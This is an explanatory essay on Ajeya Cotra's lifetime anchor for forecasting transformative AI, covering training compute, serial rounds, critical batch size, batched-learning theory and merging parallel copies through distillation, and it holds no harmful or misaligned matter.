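# How far AI can shorten a lifetime of learning, and where real time still sets the pace

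## What is the lifetime anchor, and how much time does it assume?

The lifetime anchor is the hypothesis that training a transformative AI would take about as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. A transformative AI is one whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. The hypothesis comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Training is the stage in which a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, change step by step in response to data or experience. Researchers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

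Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train a transformative model, so she had to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. The brain served as a proof of concept, according to a summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. But nobody knows which biological process should count as the brain's "training". It could be one childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra listed six candidates and gave each a weight. In the table, 1e28 means a one followed by 28 zeros.

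| Hypothesis | Median training computation | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 1e28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

The three neural network hypotheses start from a network somewhat more powerful than the brain and extrapolate how much data it would need. They differ in effective horizon length, which is how much experience, measured in time, the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and the evolution anchor adds up the computation of every animal brain since the first neurons.

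The combined forecast had a median of around 2050, which now looks about twenty years too late, though the general approach of counting computation has held up much better than the date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces the miss mainly to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year.

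### From a brain to 1e24 FLOP

The lifetime anchor needs only two numbers. One is the brain's rate of computation. A human brain has somewhere between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Drawing on a separate investigation by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra took 1e15 FLOP per second as the central estimate of the computation that would match this activity. The other number is the time it takes to grow up. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity. Hence:

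1e15 FLOP per second × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The first factor is much less certain than the second, and Cotra used a range of values for it. Counting time from conception would barely change the estimate.

Even in 2020, 1e24 FLOP was a small amount of training compute. AlphaStar, the program that DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, had already used about 1e23 FLOP, a tenth as much. Cotra doubted that so little compute could train a transformative model, and moved the median up about a thousandfold, to 1e27 FLOP.

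Cotra's most concrete reason for doubting the lifetime anchor was that existing models needed far more experience than one person gets. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person would need about 3,000 years to read that much, or 100 lifetimes of 32 years each. OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, went through about 7,000 years of play, or 200 lifetimes. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, went through 400,000 years, which Cotra rounds to 10,000 lifetimes. Professional players of these games train for a few years. None of the three programs was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to think that a more capable model would need less experience.

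Another consideration was model size. Cotra's other estimates assume that engineers will need a model about ten times as computationally heavy as the brain. A heavier model needs more computation to process each piece of data, and it usually has more parameters, which require more data. Training a model ten times as heavy therefore takes roughly a hundred times as much computation. There was also an analogy with other technologies. In a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, human-made artefacts consumed about ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but cost about a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much to manufacture. In this analogy, raising a brain corresponds to manufacturing the artefact, and running a brain corresponds to powering it. Finally, evolution may give babies a head start, such as a feel for faces, for the structure of language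 and for how solid objects behave, which a model would need extra computation to learn.

None of this yields a factor of exactly 1,000, and Cotra calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. The resulting distribution has a median of 1,000 times the brain's lifetime computation, but it is extremely wide, with a long tail towards higher values.

### Why the hypothesis got so little weight

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor about 5%, the lowest weight of the six. The anchor could be right if a transformative model is far smaller than a brain and can learn from feedback that arrives within seconds. It could also be right if researchers, after a few years of effort, teach a large model to learn from far less data than 2020 trends implied. Cotra considered both unlikely. The first requires engineers to beat natural selection at designing efficient brains, and the second requires a jump in sample efficiency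 (how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience) that nobody knew how to produce.

The economic argument against it was more direct. If the hypothesis were right, there was a fair chance that a company could have trained a transformative model in 2020 or earlier for between $30 million and $1 billion. Plenty of companies had that much money, and none had done it. The hypothesis also implied that world economic growth could jump from 3% a year to 30% with nothing in between. Cotra therefore gave no probability to values below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 1e27 to the 1e28 FLOP in the table.

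The market argument works well against methods that companies already knew about. It has little force against a learning algorithm that nobody has found, because no company could have paid for a training run that used it. Cotra's numbers are explicitly conditional on the architectures and algorithms of 2020, so the 5% is best read as a judgement on those. It doesn't settle how little compute a machine could need if it learned as a child does.

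### How the anchor compares with today's training runs

Training runs had passed the anchor's 1e24 FLOP by 2022, when Google's PaLM used about 2.5e24. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its data is Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 times the anchor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites newer figures from the New York Times that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 1e27 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 1e26 FLOP, according to a passage of Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that backslashN (2026) quotes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. That figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training by trial and reward. A reply on the same page says Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

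So the largest training runs of 2026 use about 1e27 FLOP, a thousand times the raw anchor, which is where Cotra placed the median before the market correction. The corrected median is ten times higher, at 1e28, but it assumes 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress makes training about three times as efficient every year, with a plausible range from two to six. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, six years of progress would make each operation 64 times as effective. The 1e27 FLOP used in 2026 would then do the work of at least 6e28 FLOP in 2020, about six times the corrected median.

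But the tenfold jump in economic growth that Cotra used to mark a transformative model has not happened. Perhaps the true requirement is further out in the long tail, or fits one of the hypotheses that require more computation. Perhaps the models are nearly there and the economy lags behind them. Or computation may no longer be the limiting factor, and models may instead lack a child's ability to learn from little experience, or some kinds of experience that no data set contains. Training totals show that a lifetime's worth of computation is no longer hard to obtain, but they are not enough to determine which of these explanations is right.

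The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, could now perform 1e24 FLOP in roughly half an hour if it ran at a third of its peak speed. It has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. One H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, which is also Cotra's figure for one brain. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest site in December 2025 could already complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, each using well over 1e24 FLOP.

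### Computation, experience, rounds and waiting

A child needs 32 years and Colossus 2 needs half an hour, but the child is also gathering the experience to learn from during that time. A duration can't be worked out from a number of FLOP alone, and much confusion about the lifetime anchor comes from treating four different quantities as one.

*Computation* is the total number of operations. Developers can buy more of it per hour by adding chips.

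*Subjective experience* is how much the learner lives through, measured at human pace. Epoch AI explains that a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process the three or four words a person reads in a second. A model that processes 3,000 words in a real second therefore gains roughly a thousand subjective seconds of experience. Learners can differ enormously in how much computation they use per subjective second. AlphaStar used a tenth of a human lifetime's computation for 10,000 lifetimes of play, or around 1e10 FLOP per second of experience. The brain uses about 100,000 times as much per second.

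*Serial rounds* are cycles of acting, seeing the result and updating, where each cycle depends on what was learned in the previous one. For example, a chemist who needs today's result to choose tomorrow's experiment cannot run both today, whereas two students can read different chapters at the same time.

*Wall-clock time* is the time that passes in the outside world, and Cotra's experience totals show how loosely it relates to the other measures. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a matter of weeks because it could run a great many games in parallel. Training GPT-3 involved even less waiting. The text already existed, so the correct next word was always there to check against, and nobody had to respond during the 3,000 years' worth of reading. Both cases are favourable, though, because computer games and finished text are about as free of the physical world's delays as learning material can be.

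Cotra's model was built to price computation and has no separate term for wall-clock time, though Cotra discusses the subject in passing. Cotra expected a transformative model running at human speed to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes a second, where a forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. For training on tasks that last subjective years, Cotra thought the model would need thousands of passes a second, because the training would otherwise take too long. Such a model could also get only a tiny share of its experience from dealing with people, who cannot speed up to match. In one of Cotra's sketches, a model works on a theorem or a novel for a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, and then a person judges the result. This speed-up of several thousand times is conceivable because work on a theorem needs nothing from the outside world until somebody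 checks it.

Another of Cotra's suggestions would reduce the computation needed for training but not the time. In some tasks, an agent acts only briefly at the start, and its actions then play out until the outcome is known. Cotra lists this among the ways to make training cheaper, and it does save money on chips, because the model doesn't have to run while it waits. But the wait is as long as before.

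### A simple account of the time

The following formula keeps these quantities apart:

**wall-clock time = serial rounds × (episode length ÷ speed-up + outside delay + update time)**

An episode is one stretch of acting, such as a game, a conversation or a test of a robot's grip. Its length is measured in subjective time. The speed-up is how many times faster than real life the learner and its surroundings can run together. Both have to be fast, because a fast model talking to a person still has to wait for the person to reply. The outside delay is the time between the end of the episode and a usable result, and the update time is how long the computers take to change the model. Episodes and outside delay together make up interaction time, which faster updating does not shorten.

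The number of copies does not appear in the formula, but copies allow many episodes to happen within a single round. If there are too few copies to run all of a round's episodes at once, they have to work in shifts, and the episode time counts once for each shift.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly learning time depends on the number of rounds. A learner needs one human lifetime of experience, 1e9 seconds, divided into about 278,000 one-hour episodes. Everything runs at real-time speed, and updates take negligible time.

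| Arrangement | Wait for each verdict | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|
| One learner, one episode after another | none | 32 years |
| 10,000 copies, nothing to learn in order | none | 28 hours |
| 10,000 copies, 1,000 serial rounds | none | 42 days |
| 10,000 copies, 1,000 serial rounds | 30 days | 82 years |
| 10,000 copies, 50 serial rounds | 30 days | 4 years |

If the episodes don't have to be learned in order, the copies can divide the work. Each takes about 28 one-hour episodes, so the whole lifetime takes about 28 hours. If each verdict took 30 days, the waits could overlap, and the copies would finish in about 31 days.

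If the episodes must run in 1,000 serial rounds, each round contains only 278 episodes, so more than 97% of the copies sit idle. Adding another 10,000 copies would save no time. The work takes a thousand hours, or 42 days, only because each round must end before the next begins. Running everything at ten times real speed would cut that to about four days.

If each round has to wait 30 days for its result, the waits alone in a thousand rounds add up to 82 years, two and a half times the human lifetime that the copies were meant to shorten. The tenfold speed-up then saves only about 37 days out of 82 years. Using fewer rounds helps much more. With 50 rounds of about 5,600 episodes each, the copies can still run all the episodes in a round at once, and the learner gathers the same experience with the same computation in about four years, a twentieth of the time.

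The formula helps locate the bottleneck in a particular case, but it will overstate the time wherever developers find ways to continue training while they wait for feedback. For instance, a learner can start new episodes before feedback on the last ones arrives, although it will then be working from slightly outdated lessons. Some feedback is also much faster, and most of what a child learns, from walking to grammar, brings feedback within seconds. Slow feedback determines the finishing date only if later learning depends on it.

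Four years is shorter than a human childhood but long by the AI industry's standards. Epoch AI calculates that training runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer who started later, with better chips and algorithms, would overtake them. The largest runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and should reach that limit around 2027. The calculation applies to runs that keep their chips busy. The limit would be less strict for a project that spent most of its time waiting, because it could lend its chips out, though better algorithms would still arrive during the wait. A developer who kept to nine months would have time for nine rounds if every verdict took 30 days.

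## Can many copies learning at once replace one long life?

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote a post about what the lifetime anchor would mean if human intelligence rested on a learning algorithm that nobody had yet worked out. As a worst case, Byrnes assumed that copies of such a learner couldn't divide a childhood's learning among themselves, so a single copy would have to go through all of it. In the comments, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that the speed of a single copy hardly matters, because developers would run many at once. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, learned in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at the same time, each at a reasonable pace. Gwern also argued that harder mixtures of tasks give more copies useful work to do, and that a developing AGI could use as much parallel hardware as its developers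 had.

Byrnes turned the objection into a thought experiment. Engineers make ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old, and each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asked whether the engineers could then put everything the copies had learned into one model, and whether that model would be as good as one that did the ten activities in turn. Byrnes expected a machine learning engineer to say yes, because the field does this routinely, and a biologist to say no, because brains don't learn this way.

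Gwern dismissed the biologist's answer because animals can't split and merge, so they would learn serially even if their learning algorithms allowed parallel learning. Byrnes didn't hold the biologist's view either and agreed that parallel experience would help, but wanted to know whether it might cut 30 subjective years to 15, five, or two. Some subjects have to be learned in order. People learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before advanced topics such as nonabelian cohomology. Byrnes was still cautiously optimistic about splitting the work if the copies studied sufficiently different things and merged often enough.

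Gwern is right that the serial learning of animals isn't evidence against parallel learning, though it isn't evidence for it either. Gwern's positive evidence comes from neural networks, but Byrnes had assumed a different kind of algorithm, which can't be tested because nobody has found it. We can only go by the known algorithms, and with those, copies run into two limits even if engineers can merge their lessons perfectly. Extra experience eventually stops improving each update, and some experience is out of reach until the learner has mastered something else.

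### Eighty times human speed

Byrnes estimated the training time from AlphaStar's 14-day run. The lifetime anchor requires ten times as much computation, so at the same rate it would take 140 days. Thirty subjective years in 140 days is about 80 subjective seconds per real second. More money and better chips would shorten the training time further. But Byrnes's estimate depends on the brain-like algorithm parallelising at least as well as AlphaStar's did.

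AlphaStar's training used 1e23 FLOP over 14 days, or about 8e16 FLOP per second, which is enough to run about 80 human brains by Cotra's central estimate. The same chips could run one learner at 80 times human speed or 80 learners at human speed. In 140 days, the single fast learner would live through a whole childhood in the usual order, while each of the 80 slower learners would live through only 140 days of one.

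A brain-like model might have to learn from many copies at once, as AlphaStar did, if a single copy can't run much faster than a human brain. Byrnes considered a benchmark of how fast computers pass messages around a large network. The supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite run one brain in real time by that measure, which made speeds far above human look unlikely. Byrnes suspected that the benchmark was too pessimistic. Most connections in a brain are short, so most messages would stay within one chip, and Byrnes estimated the traffic between chips at roughly a thousandth of the benchmark's figure. A single copy that learns much faster than a human is therefore possible but unproven.

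By the same arithmetic, Colossus 2 needs half an hour for a lifetime's computation, which is equivalent to running around 500,000 brains at human pace for half an hour each. How much would a learner gain from those 500,000 half-hours?

### Why extra copies stop helping

To update a neural network, the computer runs it on a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which is the direction to change the parameters so that the network does better on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small distance in the average direction. Updates have to happen one after another because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Within an update, though, different copies of the network can process different examples at the same time.

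A single example gives a poor estimate of the best direction for an update, and averaging over a batch of examples removes some of the noise. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) studied how far this can go. When the batch is small, the average gradient is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates needed. When the batch is very large, the average is already close to the true gradient, so two different batches give almost the same direction. Doubling the batch then doubles the work and saves almost no time.

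The critical batch size lies between these extremes. It can be estimated from the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is the variance of the gradients across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The trade-off that McCandlish and colleagues derived can be written as two formulas:

**updates = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)**

**examples = minimum examples × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)**

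The critical batch size equals the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of updates. Training at exactly this size takes twice the minimum number of each.

Suppose a learner needs at least 278,000 one-hour episodes, the same lifetime as before, and has a critical batch size of 1,000 episodes. It then needs at least 278 updates. Suppose also that each copy contributes one episode to each update and everything runs at human speed.

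| Copies | Updates | Episodes in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 278,278 | 278,278 | 32 years |
| 100 | 3,058 | 305,800 | 127 days |
| 1,000 | 556 | 556,000 | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 306 | 3.1 million | 13 days |
| 1,000,000 | 278 | 278 million | 12 days |

The first hundred copies cut the time by a factor of 91 and use only 10% more experience. Going from 10,000 copies to a million saves about one day and uses 91 times as much experience. Learning takes at least 278 updates, no matter how many copies there are. If the results for each update took 30 days to arrive, those 278 updates would take almost 23 years.

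There is a minimum number of sequential updates because even a perfect gradient gives only the best direction from the model's current parameters, and that direction changes once the parameters move. In one of Gwern's examples, an image-recognition network needed 117,000 updates with small batches, but only 3,000 when every update used the whole data set. With unlimited hardware, training would be 39 times faster, but those 3,000 updates would still have to happen in order.

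### Do harder tasks make room for more copies?

The early measurements support Gwern. McCandlish and colleagues found average critical batch sizes of about 200 images for recognising handwritten digits and 15,000 for ImageNet, a much more varied set of photographs. For Atari games they ranged from 400 to 8,000 frames. For Dota 2, the figure was 3 million frames for a restricted one-against-one version and an estimated 8 million or more for the full five-a-side game. Harder tasks tend to have more varied examples and rarer rewards, so a reliable average requires more samples. The noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times that for Atari, yet training a Dota agent didn't take vastly more updates. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that much of the extra computation for more capable models may therefore run in parallel.

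However, a large critical batch size partly reflects how much experience the task demands. It is the ratio of the minimum number of examples to the minimum number of updates, so it rises whenever the first grows faster than the second. Copies can then absorb the extra experience, but they don't make a hard task any faster to learn than an easy one. If a new algorithm were as sample-efficient as a child, and needed one lifetime of play instead of AlphaStar's 10,000 but the same minimum number of updates, its critical batch size would be 10,000 times smaller. Training would be far cheaper and no slower, but far fewer copies would be useful.

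Language models show a similar pattern. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and measured the batch size at which training took 20% more updates than perfect scaling would predict. When model and data grew together, this batch size rose roughly with the square root of the scale (an exponent of 0.47). When only the model grew, it hardly changed (an exponent of 0.087), so the increase came from the data. If the pattern holds for larger runs, a run with a hundred times as much data will support a batch about nine times as large but still need more than eleven times as many updates.

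Copies are also less useful early in training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, took checkpoints of the language models OLMo 1B and 7B, continued training each with several batch sizes, and checked which ones still learned as well. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, which would take a person about two months to read nonstop. A lifetime of reading would fit into fewer than 200 updates of that size, but a model that has read so little can't yet make good use of such large batches. Merrill and colleagues also found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, so Gwern's argument from the noise scale may have been too cautious for language models. By starting with small batches and enlarging them later, they trained the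 1B model with 43% fewer updates and a slightly better result.

Gathering experience through reinforcement learning is closer to what a child does, and it can take surprisingly few updates. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model that could already reason practised mathematics problems until it scored about 77% on a competition test. This took 120 updates with 1,024 answers per update, and 15 updates with 8,192. Each run used about 123,000 answers. Doubling the batch again reduced the number of updates to 12 but used 60% more answers. Going from 120 updates to 15 only cut the time from 11.9 hours to 8.4, because the same hardware had to produce just as many answers. If every answer had taken weeks to check, that drop in updates would have mattered far more.

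The limit depends on the training recipe as well as on the task. Developers often make several updates from one set of answers, which reduces interaction with the environment. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) made eight updates from each set. The learning rate controls the length of each step, and as they raised it tenfold, their critical batch size fell from about 9,000 answers to 2,000. Larger batches took fewer, longer steps, and a long step moves the model further in a direction that was right only at the start. A common safeguard limits how far the model can drift from the version that produced the answers. Without it, runs tended to collapse after 30,000 to 50,000 answers, whatever the batch size.

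Copies can also attempt the same problem many times. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, varied the number of attempts per problem, problems per batch and updates in experiments that used about 120,000 hours of chip time. The best number of attempts rose with the amount of computation available, then levelled off, and 512 attempts per problem still worked better than 2,048. They conclude that parallel and sequential computation "are not interchangeable". They used a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a richer supply of problems could change where the best number levels off.

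Long tasks also raise the noise scale. An agent that takes 200 actions and then receives one score can't easily tell which actions earned it. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the noise scale that rises in proportion to the number of actions, and their measurements in simple control tasks also show more noise in longer tasks. They compared a method that relies only on final scores with one that trains a second network, called a critic, to judge progress during the task. In a simulated pendulum task lasting five actions, the simpler method needed four attempts per update to beat a version that relied heavily on its critic. At 200 actions, it needed 65,536. So a long task can occupy a great many copies, but some of them are making up for poor feedback, and a good critic can reduce the need for them.

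### How few rounds could be enough?

The critical batch size describes how copies reduce noise when the examples are already available. Byrnes's mathematical example concerns lessons that depend on earlier ones. A hundred copies can open a book on cohomology at once, but if none of them can multiply, a hundred readings may teach them little more than one. In reinforcement learning, the material for a later lesson may not exist until the learner has mastered the earlier ones. Beginners at the Atari game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, never see a nearly empty wall, so they can't practise for it.

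Theorists have studied how many rounds a learner needs if it can gather as much experience as it likes within each round. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with different average payouts that the player doesn't know. The player's regret is how much less they win than if they had always chosen the best machine. Clinical trials have the same structure, with treatments in place of machines. Doctors treat a group of patients together before they plan the next trial.

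A player who sees each result before the next play can keep regret proportional to the square root of T, the number of plays. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where results arrive only at the end of each of M batches. Its method plays all the remaining machines equally often, drops the clearly worse ones after each batch, and plays only the apparent winner in the last batch. Regret then grows as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). The table shows this regret for a million plays, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

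| Batches | Power of T | Regret compared with seeing every result at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10 times |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1.25 times |

Five batches are nearly as good as a million separate decisions. Gao and colleagues prove that for T plays, on the order of log log T batches are both necessary and sufficient. Squaring the number of plays, from a million to a trillion, therefore adds only about one batch. A stricter goal is to match the best possible regret when one machine is better than the rest by a clear margin, which takes roughly log T batches.

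A few rounds of communication can also make a big difference to a group. In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013), several players look for a good slot machine together. If they communicate only once, k players learn √k times as fast as one player, which is the best possible in general. Ten thousand copies that pool their results once therefore learn only a hundred times as fast as one. A modest number of further exchanges restores the full ten-thousandfold gain. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) later worked out the trade-off between rounds and speed almost exactly. These results support Byrnes's advice to merge often, but the square-root penalty applies to copies that are all investigating the same question, and Byrnes's ten copies were learning about unrelated things.

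Bandits have no prerequisites, because every machine is available from the first play, but most things in life do. If a 100-digit lock clicks after each correct digit and every attempt ends at the first mistake, ten copies can try all ten values of the next digit at once and open it in 100 rounds. A million copies can try every combination of the next six digits, so they need 17 rounds, and a trillion copies need nine. Each extra digit per round requires ten times as many copies, so opening the lock in a single round would take 10^100.

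The general results have the same form. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks of H steps with A possible actions at each step. Over K episodes, a learner with near-optimal regret needs a number of batches that grows at least as H/log_A(K) + log log K. The second term is the same as for bandits, and the first arises because the learner has to reach later steps through earlier ones. The paper's algorithm uses a number of batches proportional to H + log log K, so the lower bound can't be far below the number needed.

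In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) count how many deployments a learner needs. In each deployment, the learner sends out a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and collects a large batch of episodes before changing it. They study environments in which d numerical features describe each combination of situation and action, and each episode has H steps. If every copy must follow the same fixed rule, the number of deployments grows in proportion to d × H. If copies may behave differently, the lower bound falls to about H/log_d(NH), where N is the number of episodes per deployment. Letting copies behave differently can therefore reduce the number of deployments by a factor of roughly d, whereas adding more copies helps only through the logarithm. In the paper's medical example, patients drop out if the early stage of a treatment doesn't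 work, so doctors learn little about the later stages however many patients they enrolled.

These worst-case theorems show that some environment in the class requires that many rounds for a learner that knows almost nothing about it in advance. The batch may be large, but it can't grow exponentially with the length of the task. Otherwise, a single deployment could try practically every policy, as 10^100 copies could with the lock. The theorems also leave out constant factors, so we can't use them to predict dates.

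Real learners can often avoid the worst case. Somebody who has opened one lock may notice a pattern that helps with the next, and a demonstration can reveal many digits at once. Huang and colleagues note that the bound can fall if the learner's starting points already cover the environment well. Saved games give a player such starting points, and textbooks do something similar for a student, because the author has already been through the earlier rounds. Even a learner that can examine any situation it likes needs some rounds, but *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves only that the number must grow with log log d, which is tiny for any realistic d. The long waits arise when a learner has to go through earlier situations to reach later ones.

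### How much of a lifetime has to happen in order?

The answer to Byrnes's question about 15, five or two years depends on how much of the learning has to happen in order. Suppose a fixed share of a 30-year childhood is sequential and copies can divide up the rest perfectly. With unlimited copies learning at human speed, the childhood would take 15 years if half of it were sequential, five if a sixth were, and two if a fifteenth were.

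With many copies, even a very small share of learning that has to happen in order matters. Eighty copies at human speed finish in about 140 days only if almost nothing has to happen in order. If 1% does, they need about 245 days. For the half-million copies on Colossus 2, the same 1% raises the time from half an hour to 110 days.

Nobody has measured how much of the learning in a human childhood has to happen in sequence. School subjects build on each other, but a large part of growing up is practice in skills that have little to do with one another. Language models also learn easy and hard material from the same shuffled text. I would tentatively infer from current systems that the sequential part is small for knowledge that people have already written down.

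Having to learn things in order also adds little time when each round is short. AlphaZero's later games depended on what it learned from earlier ones, yet its whole training took only hours.

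## Can what separate copies learn be combined and passed on?

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that engineers can merge what the copies learn. The several ways to do this differ in what passes from one model to another, and most lose some of what the copies learned.

### What passes from one model to another

The safest way to combine what copies learn is to keep them all on the same parameters. Each copy sends back trajectories, which are records of what it did and what happened. A central computer makes one update from the whole pool and sends the new parameters to every copy. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) work this way, sharing recordings of their ordinary work. The training system picks out successful runs that are relevant to situations where robots failed. The central computer gets the full record of each copy's experience, but somebody has to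 store it, train on all of it and have permission to see it. The limits on batch size still apply.

If the copies have already learned different things, engineers can average their parameters (weights) number by number. This takes no data and almost no computation. But a single parameter can affect many skills, so a change that helped one copy may spoil what another copy learned. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, refers to a "see-saw effect" in which improving one domain may degrade another.

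Distillation passes on behaviour instead of parameters. In the off-policy form, a teacher model writes answers and a student model trains to imitate them. To combine several specialists, engineers collect answers from each one and train a single student on the mixture, as *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) sets out. The teachers have to write every answer, which takes computation, and the student sees only the situations that teachers get into. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an American AI company, explains that when a student makes an early mistake no teacher would make, it ends up in a situation it hasn't seen in training, and its errors compound.

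In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each token of it:

**grade = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)**

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the grade is about −2.3, and the update makes the student less likely to produce that token. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, but the answer is zero because the ice cubes melt. The teacher gave its lowest grades to the words that led to the mistake and did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole answer a single grade.

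This grading takes little computation because the teacher processes a finished text once instead of writing one. The two models must divide text into the same tokens, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software. The student must also have some chance of producing the right tokens, or there is nothing to reward. When the knowledge is entirely new, developers usually train the student on documents or written answers first.

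A language model can also learn from its context, the text it is given, without any change to its parameters. *Cortex* (2026) points out that the benefit disappears when the text is removed. Developers can store the lessons as notes and give them to other copies, though anything the notes leave out is lost. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), such notes remained useful when a different model read them. To move the notes into the parameters, engineers use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the notes in its context, and the student is trained without them until it behaves as if it had read them. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies this method to lessons that a model drew from its own attempts at problems, without access to the correct answers.

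### Is distillation cheaper than reinforcement learning?

The most widely cited figures come from Alibaba's Qwen team, and Thinking Machines reproduces them. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 chip hours. On-policy distillation raised the same starting model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 chip hours. But chip hours depend on the software and hardware, and the 1,800 hours leave out the computing needed to create the teacher.

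*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation with GRPO at equal FLOP. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. Both methods used the same starting model, questions and number of attempts, and the computation used to run the teacher counted towards distillation's total. Distillation from an outside teacher generally did worse than GRPO. On a programming test, GRPO reached 46.4% with 6e17 FLOP, while distillation from a much larger model peaked at 28.7% after more than a hundred times as much computation. Distillation did worse even on questions that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher usually got right, where detailed grading should help most.

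A copy of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning was a reliable teacher. On mathematics, reinforcement learning with GRPO took about 1e19 FLOP to reach 33.9%. Distilling the result back into the original model took 2e17 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Larger teachers trained the same way were stronger, but their students did no better.

Liu and colleagues suggest part of the reason. Students caught up more fully when they and their teachers started with similar lists of likely next tokens. This doesn't explain the Qwen result, which came from a separate teacher. Qwen's student had already trained on teacher-written answers, which might have helped, but when Liu and colleagues tried a similar warm start, reinforcement learning still did better. For now, distillation looks dependable between related models, but nobody has identified the details that determine whether it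 works with an unrelated teacher.

The fiftyfold reduction in compute also applies only after someone has used 1e19 FLOP to train the first skilled model. Since that model already exists, distilling it back into its own ancestor is pointless unless the student also learns something else.

### Combining specialists

Specialists in different subjects can be combined into one model. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist in mathematics and one in programming, using 1.07e19 FLOP in total, then distilled both into a single student, which added 5% to the computation. With four specialists, distillation added 8%. The two-subject student needed 42% less computation, including the specialists' training, to match a model that had learned both subjects together. The specialists can also train at the same time. This is close to Byrnes's thought experiment with the ten copies, and the engineer's answer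 was right.

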